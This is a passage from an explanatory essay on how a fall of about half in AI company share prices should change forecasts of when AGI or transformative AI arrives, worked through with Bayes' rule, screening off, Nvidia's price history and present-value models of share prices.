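# What a crash in AI share prices should do to estimates of when AGI will arrive

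## What is being asked when a crash is set against AGI forecasts?

Investors value AI companies, and the companies that supply their chips and data centres, by the profits they expect from them, much of which lie years ahead. AI forecasters also look years ahead, to estimate when machines will match people at most intellectual work. These questions overlap, so a steep fall in AI share prices raises the question of how far a reasonable person who expected human-level AI soon should change that expectation.

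AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that by 6 November the S&P 500 index of large American companies had lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq had entered a correction (a drop of at least a tenth from its peak). The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) described another bad day on 4 December. These index falls are much smaller than an AI market crash, which here means a fall of about half in the value of AI companies.

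### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, but writers set the threshold differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sets a much higher threshold, requiring an AI to be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the terminology, describes an earlier comparison of nine definitions and a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the yes-or-no question with five levels of generality. An AI at their fourth level can handle most human cognitive domains, and one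 at the fifth can handle all of them. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give different dates for AGI if only one of them counts a fourth-level system.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI", which defines AI by its consequences: it must bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. Karnofsky had already given a more detailed version, which an AI could meet in any of several ways. It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could perform all the functions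 of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives the transition. An AI could therefore be transformative without being AGI, if it were superhuman in a few important sciences and mediocre elsewhere.

What a crash can show depends on whether the forecast is about AGI or transformative AI. Suppose that AI systems pass every test in *A Definition of AGI* but firms take ten years to reorganise their work around AI. Disappointed investors might sell, and the economic transition in Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI would come late, but AGI would have arrived no later. A crash caused by slow adoption would therefore be evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, but would reveal almost nothing about the date of AGI.

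In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates. For example, the first milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead puts 60% on its arrival by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves 20% for the five years in between and 20% for later or never. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast gave a single point on such a distribution, at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

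Reducing a forecast distribution to one year obscures how the forecast has changed. The most likely single year (the mode) usually comes before the date by which the chance reaches 50% (the median), because the forecaster's uncertainty extends over many later years. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the journalists had compared an old mode with a new median. Such a comparison adds the gap between the two statistics to any real change in the forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and had since moved to December 2030.

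Asking whether a crash "pushes AGI back" invites the same mistake. For example, someone might start from Halstead's figures and, after a crash, put the probability of AGI at 50% before 2030 and 75% before 2035 (these two numbers are invented). They have changed their mind by a definite amount, but they still think AGI is as likely as not to arrive before 2030. It would be wrong to say either that they had given up on near-term AI or that they had ignored the crash.

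### Which prices, and how large a fall

An AI market crash here means a fall of about half or more, within a year or so, in the value of companies whose share price depends mainly on AI. The threshold is a convention, but *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) also counts an industry as having crashed when its price drops by 50%. Such falls are very rare for the American market as a whole. Goetzmann and colleagues found only nine months since 1792 when the market was at least 50% below its level a year earlier, and these came from fewer than nine separate events because the twelve-month windows overlap.

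A halving is much less remarkable for a single company. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, noted that option prices implied annual swings of about 60% in the shares of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. From this he estimated about a 15% chance that the shares would fall by more than half within a year, even if markets were working perfectly well. The definition therefore requires a fall across a group of companies. It also helps to compare the group with the rest of the market, as Goetzmann and colleagues do for some of their industry measures, because if a recession halves all share prices, the fall in AI shares is not specific to AI.

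"Crash" is a safer word than "bubble" because anyone can look up whether a price has halved. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* uses "bubble" in the usual sense of a period when prices stand far above what the underlying long-term prospects justify. To know that AI shares are in a bubble, one must already know roughly what AI will earn, which is close to the question in dispute.

The relevant prices differ in how purely they reflect AI. Shares in chip makers such as Nvidia come nearest to a direct bet on AI spending. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, build most of the data centres, but their share prices also depend on their other businesses, which include advertising, software and groceries. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money privately. A private company's valuation changes only when somebody negotiates a new deal, so a loss of confidence can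 take months to appear in it.

The fourth group is debt. The Guardian's report *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) describes high-yield "junk" borrowing by the data-centre operators CoreWeave and TeraWulf, and rapid growth in securities that pay investors from the rent technology companies owe data-centre owners. A lender gains nothing extra if AI is spectacularly profitable but loses money if the rent stops, so a fall in the price of AI debt mainly reflects fear about payments over the next few years. The computer scientist David Bader warned in the same report that trouble could spread through several debt markets at once if AGI did not arrive when expected.

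None of these prices measures investment or revenue. When one investor sells Nvidia shares to another, Nvidia neither receives nor loses any money. A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so it can halve while this year's sales are still rising. Todd thought a crash might happen if AI revenues just failed to double in a year. If so, share prices could crash even though revenues grew by 80%, because investors had expected 100%.

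Investment also has its own causes. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital expenditure, the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. By then Microsoft had cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Meanwhile, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong revenue growth at both companies' cloud businesses.

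A fall in share prices can still reduce investment in several ways. A company that sells new shares after a crash raises less for each one, and a company that pays its engineers partly in shares must give them more shares or lose staff. Lenders who have seen existing data-centre debt lose value will want higher interest on the next loan. Start-ups without revenue are the most exposed, as Todd pointed out, because they depend on venture capitalists to keep funding them. A hyperscaler with a large income from other businesses can keep building for as long as its managers want to.

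One of the three methods in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on a general index of AI capability. The method does not use share prices, so a crash that did not affect revenue would not change its forecast.

### Evidence and cause

In October 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people expect AGI within years or decades, asked the others how far a burst bubble would change their minds. The questioner strongly suspected that there was a bubble, arguing that large language models had deep weaknesses, that each tenfold increase in computing power was bringing less improvement at a price the industry could hardly afford, and that investors were counting on productivity gains that had not appeared. Some of this has held up poorly, since by August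 2026 Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI had doubled the speed of software engineers at the leading AI companies. The question does not depend on the questioner's own views, though.

One reply distinguished finance as an input to AGI from finance as an indicator of it. The rest of the analysis depends on this distinction, so each role needs a name.

An evidential update is the change in a timeline that comes from learning something. If shares halve because investors have discovered that larger models no longer improve, AGI was already further off than outsiders thought, and they learn this from the crash. Causal delay is the change that comes from the crash itself, when AI development loses money, chips or people. That loss slows development even if the crash reveals nothing about how hard AGI is to build.

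Two imaginary cases show the difference between a crash that delays AI development and a crash that provides evidence about it. In the first, AI shares halve for reasons nobody can identify, and governments immediately replace all the lost funding. The crash causes no delay, so any change to a forecast must rest on what the fall suggests investors knew. In the second, a banking panic unrelated to AI shuts the credit markets for two years and data-centre construction stops. An observer who knows the whole story learns nothing about AI from the fall in share prices, but should still expect AGI to arrive later.

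Real crashes both provide evidence about AI progress and reduce its funding. Estimating these two effects on the forecast separately and adding them up can count the same loss twice. If investors leave because spending on larger models has stopped producing much improvement, the money they withdraw would have bought little progress anyway. Lost funding therefore causes the least delay when the crash is most informative about AI. If investors leave for reasons unrelated to AI, the withdrawn money might have bought a great deal of progress.

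How much the money matters also depends on what AGI requires, and the forum users disagreed about that. The person who had drawn the distinction thought that losing capital would matter most if AGI comes from scaling up present methods. The questioner doubted that much of the capital was funding fundamental research rather than data centres and ideas that companies can quickly turn into products. If AGI needs new ideas that the boom was not funding, the end of the boom would do little to delay it. Someone cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 had gone to research, experiments and unreleased models. The questioner reasonably replied that experiments on the next product are not the same as basic science.

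Another point in the reply was that anyone who would lengthen their timeline after a collapse in AI shares should have shortened it during the rise, for the same reason. A forecaster who ignored the rise but cites the collapse is choosing evidence to suit a conclusion.

Todd had set out both routes in May 2024. A crash would reduce the capital available to AI companies and, depending on its cause, might also show that investors expected slower near-term deployment. He expected these effects together to lengthen timelines modestly, and wrote that a 50% fall might move his own estimate for transformative AI by a couple of years. He believed the market was still underpricing AI's long-term impact, and held about half of his share portfolio in AI companies.

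### Two simple answers

A shorter answer than Todd's is that a crash shows AGI will not arrive soon. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* leans towards this answer. It lists mixed signals from the stock market and AI companies' failure to make profits among the signs that language models are not on the path to AGI, and argues that if they were, we should expect a wave of new products and serious disruption in the job market. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is more cautious, and asks people who expect AGI soon to do some soul-searching if the bubble bursts, as happened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The reasoning behind both has some force, since people with fortunes at stake would be unlikely to sell, at half price, companies that were about to automate most of the world's work.

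The opposite answer is that a crash is irrelevant. Whether a machine can do a scientist's job is a technical matter, and researchers can test the machine. Share prices move for many reasons. Todd recalled that Nvidia's shares had fallen 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Someone who calls a crash irrelevant to AGI forecasts is claiming both that the fall in share prices carries no information about when AGI will arrive and that the lost money makes no difference to when it does. A person can accept either claim without the other. The forum user who distinguished share prices as an indicator from money as an input came close to accepting only the first. That user would have changed their estimates only slightly after an unexplained fall, but a good deal if there had been a real shortage of money for training new models.

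## How does probability theory say to update on a crash?

The two simple answers disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a crash if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is not near. The ratio is 1 if a crash is irrelevant, because a crash is then equally probable either way, and close to 0 if a crash proves that AGI is far off. Bayes' rule combines the ratio with the earlier forecast to give a new one.

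### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability back. Bets also express odds. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if there was one. Those stakes are fair if the odds of a crash are 1 to 5, a probability of one in six.

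In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the news, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* derives from the rule. Because only the ratio matters, a crash with probabilities of 7% and 10% under the two hypotheses would move a forecast as far as one with probabilities of 70% and 100%.

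People easily confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were aged 75 or over, but only about 8% of Americans that age died that year. Similarly, even if a halt in AI progress would crash the market, it doesn't follow that a given crash probably came from a halt, because halts may be rare and other causes of crashes common.

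### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that transformative AI is coming by 2030, where "coming" means it would arrive by then if investment continued as planned. This definition leaves out, for now, any delay that a crash would cause. If transformative AI is coming, the forecaster sees a 35% chance of an AI market crash in the next two years, since investors can run out of money or patience just before a technology succeeds. If it is not coming, the chance of a crash is 50%.

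The prior odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 0.47, which is a probability of about 32%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Transformative AI is coming in 400 of 1,000 imaginary futures, and 140 of those 400 contain a crash. It is not coming in the other 600, and 300 of those contain a crash. A forecaster who learns only that there has been a crash must be in one of the 440 futures that contain one, and transformative AI is coming in 140 of them.

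An eight-point drop is moderate, and its size depends on the two crash probabilities. If they were 0.45 and 0.50, the forecast would fall only to about 38%. If they were 0.20 and 0.50, it would fall to 21%. A doctor who uses a screening test can look up how often it comes back positive in sick people and in healthy ones. Nobody has such records for crashes before transformative AI, so forecasters have to estimate the probabilities by judgement. They would do well to write down their estimates before a crash, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose numbers that give the answer they want.

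Someone who already believes that AI shares are in a bubble should learn less about AI than most people when it bursts. They expect a crash however good the technology turns out to be, and might put its probability at 0.80 if AGI arrives by the forecast date and 0.90 if it doesn't. The crash would then lower a 40% forecast of AGI by that date only to 37%.

### Splitting the crash by cause

The forecaster can update more accurately by asking why the crash happened. Suppose every crash is either a financing crash or a capability stall. In a financing crash, credit becomes scarce or investors become warier of risk, for reasons unrelated to how well AI works. In a capability stall, AI systems stop improving much and investors notice. The forecaster gives a financing crash a probability of 0.32 if transformative AI is coming and 0.34 if it is not. The corresponding probabilities for a stall are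 0.03 and 0.16. These add up to the original 0.35 and 0.50 for a crash of either kind.

The table applies these illustrative figures to four different priors.

| What happens in two years | Probability if coming | Probability if not coming | Likelihood ratio | From 10% | From 40% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, cause unknown | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 7% | 32% | 62% | 86% |
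| Financing crash | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 9% | 39% | 69% | 89% |
| Capability stall | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 2% | 11% | 30% | 63% |
| No crash | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 13% | 46% | 75% | 92% |

A forecaster who starts at 40% ends at 39% after a financing crash and at 11% after a stall. The 32% figure for an unexplained crash is the average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of crash is. About three quarters of the crashes in the example are financing crashes.

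The size of the fall is much weaker evidence than its cause. Suppose AI shares lose more than 70% in a fifth of financing crashes and two fifths of stalls, whether or not transformative AI is coming. A forecaster who started at 40% would end at 28% knowing only that the fall was that deep, and at 33% knowing only that it was shallower. Even if every stall produced a fall of more than 70%, a fall that deep would lower the forecast only to 22%, because some financing crashes would be that deep too. Once the forecaster knows the cause, the depth doesn't change the forecast in this example, because depth is evidence only about the cause.

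Early news about a crash seldom settles why it happened. The forecaster can then average the two answers, weighting each by the current probability of its cause, as long as the news affects the probability of transformative AI only through what it shows about the cause. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the crash came from a stall should forecast about 36%, and someone who thinks the chance is 50% should forecast about 25%. Investigating why prices fell is therefore likely to improve the forecast more than measuring how far they fell.

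The prior also matters, so two people who agree completely about what a crash means can still disagree about AI afterwards. Each event multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but the change in percentage points is smaller for people who were already nearly certain. A financing crash changes anyone's estimate by no more than two points. After a stall, a forecaster who started at 90% would still be at 63%, well above the other forecaster's initial 40%.

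### Conservation of expected evidence

If a crash lowers the forecast, the absence of a crash has to raise it. In the example, two years without a crash have a probability of 0.65 if transformative AI is coming and 0.50 if it is not, which takes the forecast from 40% to about 46%. The overall chance of a crash is 44%. Weighting the two possible results by their probabilities gives the starting figure again:

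0.44 × 32% + 0.56 × 46% = 40%

Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. LessWrong's reference entry of the same title lists older names for it, including the law of total expectation. Today's probability is already an average over everything the forecaster might learn tomorrow. If the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts were lower than today's forecast, the forecaster would have a reason to lower today's at once.

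Yudkowsky illustrated the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof that the accused was a witch, and so did a good life, because witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. A sceptic about AI who treats rising share prices as proof of empty hype and falling prices as proof that the technology has failed makes the same mistake. So does an enthusiast who counts every rise as confirmation and dismisses every fall as noise.

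Under this rule, a forecaster can still predict which way their forecast will probably move. The philosopher Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, called it a common misconception that they can't. The forecaster in the example will more likely than not end up at 46%, but the less likely fall to 32% is larger, so the two balance. Carlsmith also pointed out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. A forecaster at 40% who thinks the boom will probably raise their forecast to 80% should already be above 40%.

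The rarer crashes are, the less each year without one should raise the forecast. If the probabilities of a crash were 0.07 and 0.10, a crash would still lower the forecast from 40% to 32%, but two years without one would raise it only to 41%. People who think crashes are rare can therefore shorten their timelines very little during a boom and lengthen them a lot after a crash without contradicting themselves.

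With the original figures, a forecaster cannot ignore a year without a crash. If the risk of a crash stays constant over the two years, the forecast should rise from 40% to 43% after a quiet first year, leaving aside anything else the forecaster learns. A crash in the second year should then lower it to 33%. A forecaster who ignored the quiet year would still be at 40% before the crash and would fall to 31%. That is only two or three points too low, but someone who repeats the mistake in every boom and crash will drift towards ever longer timelines without evidence to justify them. The forum user who wanted rises and falls to count alike was therefore right, at least when crashes are this common.

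### How often Nvidia's shares halve

The likelihood ratio for an unexplained crash was as high as 0.70 only because financing crashes were common. Without them, every crash in the example would be a stall and the forecast would drop to 11%. The more often an event happens for reasons unrelated to a hypothesis, the weaker it is as evidence about that hypothesis. It therefore matters how often AI shares ordinarily fall by half, and Nvidia has the longest useful record.

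Todd used this record when he wrote that Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than 50% in 2018 and again in 2020, and by 60% in 2022. Two of the three figures are correct. Trefis' *Is NVIDIA Stock Built to Withstand More Downside?* (2026) gives the dates and prices of the main peaks and troughs, and Total Real Returns (2026) lists calendar-year returns.

| Episode | Todd's figure | Peak to trough | Calendar year |
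|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 50% | −56.1%, 1 October to 24 December 2018 | −30.8% |
| 2020 | more than 50% | −37.6%, 19 February to 16 March 2020 | +122.3% |
| 2022 | 60% | −66.4%, 29 November 2021 to 14 October 2022 | −50.3% |

Nvidia's shares did not halve in the pandemic, and they more than doubled over 2020. Whether they halved in 2022 depends on the dates chosen. Prices in Macrotrends' *NVIDIA* (2024) show a 63% fall from the start of that year to its lowest point, close to Todd's figure.

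His general point still holds after the correction, because Nvidia's shares had halved several times before 2018. The Macrotrends prices imply that the shares lost more than half their value within at least seven of the 25 calendar years from 2000 to 2024 (2000, 2002, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2018 and 2022). In 2002 they lost almost 90%. Nvidia mainly made graphics chips for most of this period, so the early falls are evidence of how volatile the company's shares are, but not evidence about AI.

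The causes also mostly had little to do with AI. Trefis' *Is Your NVIDIA Stock Built to Survive a Crash?* (2026) lists 15 market shocks since 2007, including a banking collapse, a pandemic, interest rate rises and American tariffs. Nvidia fell by an average of 28% in these shocks, compared with 16% for the S&P 500. None of the 15 was a disappointment about AI, although a list of market-wide shocks would probably omit one. Nvidia's shares usually recovered within months, but took more than eight years after the 2008 crisis.

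Another large fall can follow a calm period. yennj12's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) — Price History* puts the annual swings in Nvidia's shares at 37% for the year to August 2026, against the 60% behind Todd's estimate, so a halving looked much less likely. Yet the shares then lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, according to Bomey's (2026) *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, partly because of a scandal at the company unrelated to what AI can do.

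Nvidia's share price has halved often enough in the past that another halving would be limited evidence. It happened in seven of 25 years, or 28%. If that rate continued and each year were independent of the others, the chance of at least one halving in the four years from 2027 to 2030 would be about 73%. Suppose the chance is 73% if transformative AI is coming and 100% if it is not. Even on that extreme assumption, the likelihood ratio is 0.73, and a halving lowers a 40% forecast only to 33%.

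A halving across a whole group of AI companies happens less often than a halving of Nvidia alone, and can therefore be stronger evidence. A collapse in revenue would be rarer still, and hard to blame on nervous investors. For their bet, Remmelt and Marcus required at least two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Nvidia's total revenue in a single quarter reported in 2026 was $82 billion, so its share price could halve several times before its sales came near that threshold.

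### Screening off

So far the forecaster has seen only the crash and perhaps its cause. Real forecasters also see benchmark results, company revenues and the AI systems themselves. Investors see many of the same things, so a crash may add nothing to what the forecaster already knows.

Philosophers call this relation screening off. In the definition given by the philosopher David Papineau, W screens off the correlation between X and Y if X and Y are correlated overall but become independent given W:

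P(X and Y | W) = P(X | W) × P(Y | W)

Here X is the crash, Y is the arrival of transformative AI and W is the published evidence about AI progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* explains that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach used screening off to exclude spurious correlations from his theory of causation. A forecaster can use it to tell when one piece of evidence makes another redundant.

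Another set of invented numbers shows the effect without distinguishing the two kinds of crash. Suppose the next round of AI systems gives poor results with probability 0.20 if transformative AI is coming and 0.50 if it is not. Investors know only these results. The market crashes with probability 0.75 after poor results and 0.25 after good ones, whether or not transformative AI is coming. The overall probability of a crash is again 0.35 if transformative AI is coming and 0.50 if it is not.

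A forecaster who has seen no results and hears only about the crash goes from 40% to 32%, as before. A forecaster who has already read the results should not update on the crash. Their forecast should stay at 21% if the results were poor and at 52% if they were good. If the forecaster at 52% multiplied their odds by 0.70 anyway, their forecast would fall to 43%, even though the crash gave them no new information.

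Investors may know something that the forecaster does not, such as how an unreleased model is performing. The price then contains information that the published results don't, and the forecaster should give it weight only for that extra information. Suppose that, after poor results, the probability of a crash is 0.70 if transformative AI is coming and 0.80 if it isn't. A crash would then lower the forecast from 21% to 19%.

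One commenter in the October 2025 forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* reached a similar view without the mathematics. The commenter doubted that the market was a better guide to AGI than direct information about what models can do and how widely people use them, and also listed unrelated reasons a bubble might burst, including export controls on rare earths or trouble at the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC.

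Forecasters who overlook such connections count the same news twice. LessWrong's *Screening off* warns that ignoring how pieces of information depend on one another can lead to serious errors. In the last example, someone who lowered their forecast for the poor results and then again for the crash would end at 16% instead of 21%. The same mistake is easy to make when several share prices fall together. Suppose one disappointing announcement brings down Nvidia, a rival chip maker and a data-centre operator on the same day. A forecaster who applies the ratio of 0.70 three times will go from 40% to 19%, but the announcement justified a fall only to 32%. Experts who lengthen their timelines because of the crash also provide no new evidence, unless they know something about its cause.

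Lost funding can also be counted twice. The forecaster in the worked example estimated whether transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if investment continued as planned. After an unexplained crash, it would do so in 140 of the 440 remaining futures. If the loss of investment delays arrival past 2030 in 20 of those 140, the chance that it actually arrives by 2030 is 120 out of 440, or 27%. A forecaster who had estimated actual arrival from the start would have reached 27% directly, because the estimated probability of a crash in the futures where it arrives by 2030 would already have reflected the delay. Subtracting the delay again would give about 23%, which is too low.

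## What does the price of an AI company say about future AI?

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out in future. Investors prefer a dollar now to a dollar in ten years, and they want extra for the risk that the later dollar never comes. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return they demand for waiting and bearing that risk. At 8%, an expected payment of $100 in ten years is worth about $46 today. Adding up the present values of all expected payments gives the share price:

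price = payout in year 1 / (1 + r) + payout in year 2 / (1 + r)² + …

If payouts grow for ever at a constant rate g, which must be lower than r, the sum simplifies to:

price = next year's payout / (r − g)

Suppose investors expect a company to pay $4 a share next year and 6% more each year after that. If they demand a return of 8%, r − g is 2 percentage points and the share is worth $200. If they start demanding 10%, the gap widens to 4 points and the price halves to $100, even though nobody expects lower profits.

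The price would also halve if investors still wanted an 8% return but cut their growth forecast from 6% to 4%. The formula depends only on the difference between r and g, so the price alone cannot show whether investors have become more nervous or more pessimistic about the company.

Profit margins matter as much. Suppose the $4 is the whole profit on $20 of revenue per share, a margin of 20%. If competition cuts the margin to 10%, the payout drops to $2 and the share price to $100, even if revenue matches investors' expectations. Customers may be using as much AI as before and finding it as useful.

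In the original example, payouts more than ten years away make up 83% of the $200. AI share prices can therefore depend heavily on payouts expected in the 2030s and 2040s, which makes them very sensitive to small changes in the discount rate.

### Cash-flow news and discount-rate news

Real growth and discount rates vary from year to year. Campbell and Shiller, in *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors*, derived an approximate formula that allows for this. It leads to a way of splitting any surprise in a share's return:

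unexpected return ≈ cash-flow news − discount-rate news

Cash-flow news is the change in expected dividend growth, and discount-rate news is the change in expected returns. Both cover all future years, each counting about 4% less than the one before. The split is close to an accounting identity. If a share is expensive relative to its dividend, the dividend will grow quickly, later returns will be low, or the price must keep rising faster than dividends for ever.

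A bursting bubble counts as discount-rate news in this scheme. People who bought at the inflated price were going to earn poor returns, and people who buy after the fall can expect better ones, even though the company's prospects have not changed. Cochrane (2015), in *The sources of stock market fluctuations*, noted that the statistical facts are as consistent with fads as with rational investors.

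Discount rates matter a great deal to prices in the American market as a whole. *Presidential Address* (Cochrane, 2011) compared dividend yields between 1947 and 2009 with returns and dividend growth over the following 15 years. High prices were followed by low returns, not by the fast dividend growth that should have followed if the prices had come from correct forecasts of it. Later returns accounted for essentially all of the variation in the ratio of prices to dividends.

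That result concerns a ratio, which doesn't move when prices and dividends fall together. Cochrane attributed about half the variation in one-year returns to cash flows and half to discount rates. Over very long periods, cash flows account for nearly all of it. *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns* (1991) analysed monthly data from 1927 to 1988 and attributed a third of the variance of unexpected returns to news about dividends, a third to news about expected returns, and a third to the tendency of bad news about both to arrive together. For the post-war period, *What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets?* (1991) gave the larger role to news about future returns.

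In the 1927–88 data, a 1% rise in expected returns was associated with a fall of only 4% or 5% in share prices. The constant-growth formula predicts much bigger losses because it assumes that investors will demand the higher return permanently. But their nervousness usually fades, so a brief panic should reduce prices by less than the formula predicts.

Vuolteenaho (2002), in *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?*, found that for a typical share, the variance of cash-flow news was more than twice that of discount-rate news, meaning changes in the return investors demand. He also found that discount-rate news was highly correlated across companies. So when one AI company's shares collapse alone, the most likely reason is news about its own profits, whereas a fall in every share on the market probably means that investors have raised the return they demand.

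An AI market crash lies between these cases, and comparing AI shares with the rest of the market does not fully separate the two kinds of news. If investors demand one more percentage point of return on all shares, a company whose r − g was 2 points loses 33% of its value, and one whose r − g was 5 points loses 17%, so AI shares could fall twice as far as other shares without any bad news about AI.

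Economists still disagree about how to interpret these results. *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations* (De la O and Myers, 2021) used surveys of what people expected instead of what later happened. Expected cash-flow growth explained at least 93% of the movement in the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio and 63% of the movement in its price-earnings ratio. On this evidence, prices follow beliefs about profits, but those beliefs are often wrong. *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations* (Thesmar and Verner) studied forecasts made by an independent firm of equity analysts from 1956 to 2024. But these analysts expected lower returns when shares were expensive, and their forecasts helped to predict actual returns. *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2026) traced much of the wider dispute to different forecasts of long-run returns.

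Using survey data, De la O and Myers found that short-term expectations, not long-term ones, accounted for most of the variation in price ratios. A crash may therefore mostly reflect lower forecasts for the next year or two, which is another reason for caution in drawing conclusions about AGI from share prices. Recent AI prices fit this pattern fairly well. *Quick Take* (2026), from the asset manager Acadian, found that differences in expected earnings growth explained an unusually large share of the differences in returns between industries, and that hardware and chip companies had pulled ahead of software companies as their earnings forecasts diverged.

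High valuations are an even less reliable guide to a company's future than falls in price. *The return of return dominance* (2025) found that 75% of the differences in companies' price-earnings ratios corresponded to differences in later returns, and only 25% to differences in later earnings growth. An AI company with a very high ratio may well grow quickly, but on that record its shareholders are more likely to be disappointed than the ratio suggests. *Stock Prices, Earnings and Expected Dividends* (Campbell and Shiller, 1988) had already found that annual returns varied two to four times as much as present-value models implied.

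### A company with and without transformative AI

Even if a share price falls only because investors expect lower cash flows, the lost profits may have nothing to do with transformative AI. A simple example shows how much of a fall could come from changed beliefs about transformative AI.

Suppose a company is worth 100 if transformative AI does not arrive within the period investors care about, and 300 if it does. Both figures are present values, so they already allow for the wait. If investors simply average the two outcomes, and p is their probability of transformative AI, then:

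price = 100 × (1 − p) + 300 × p

The table gives the price at three probabilities. It also shows how the price changes if the company would be worth 1,000 with transformative AI, or only 50 because the technology might ruin it.

| Probability of transformative AI | Worth 300 with it | Worth 1,000 with it | Worth 50 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 280 | 90 |
| 10% | 120 (−14%) | 190 (−32%) | 95 (+6%) |
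| 0% | 100 (−29%) | 100 (−64%) | 100 (+11%) |

With a payoff of 300, the price falls by only 14% if investors lower their probability of transformative AI from 20% to 10%, and by 29% if they rule it out. If the price halved, it would fall from 140 to 70, which is less than the 100 the company is worth without transformative AI, so a fall that large needs another cause. Investors might expect less profit from chatbots and coding tools, or demand a higher return. If r − g doubled in both futures, the values of 100 and 300 would become 50 and 150, and the price would be 70 with the probability still at 20%.

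With a payoff of 1,000, the price would halve from 280 to 140 if investors cut their probability from 20% to 4.4%. A loss of faith in transformative AI can remove at most the part of the price that depends on it, which is 29% with a payoff of 300 and 64% with a payoff of 1,000. A forecaster can't work out the probability from the price without knowing the payoff, because a price of 140 fits both a 20% chance of being worth 300 and a 4.4% chance of being worth 1,000.

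Investors may also keep the same probability but expect transformative AI to arrive later. If they expect it five years later and discount at 10%, the extra 200 that the company gains from transformative AI is worth 124 today, and the price falls from 140 to 125, or 11%. With a payoff of 1,000, it falls by 24%. A five-year change in investors' timelines is very large by the standards of AI forecasting, but the fall it causes in this example is smaller than many that Nvidia's shares have had for unrelated reasons.

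### Who would collect the gains

The payoff in the example is what today's shareholders would receive, which may be small compared with what the technology is worth to everyone else. Value capture is the share of a technology's benefit that its makers keep as profit, and it could be low for several reasons.

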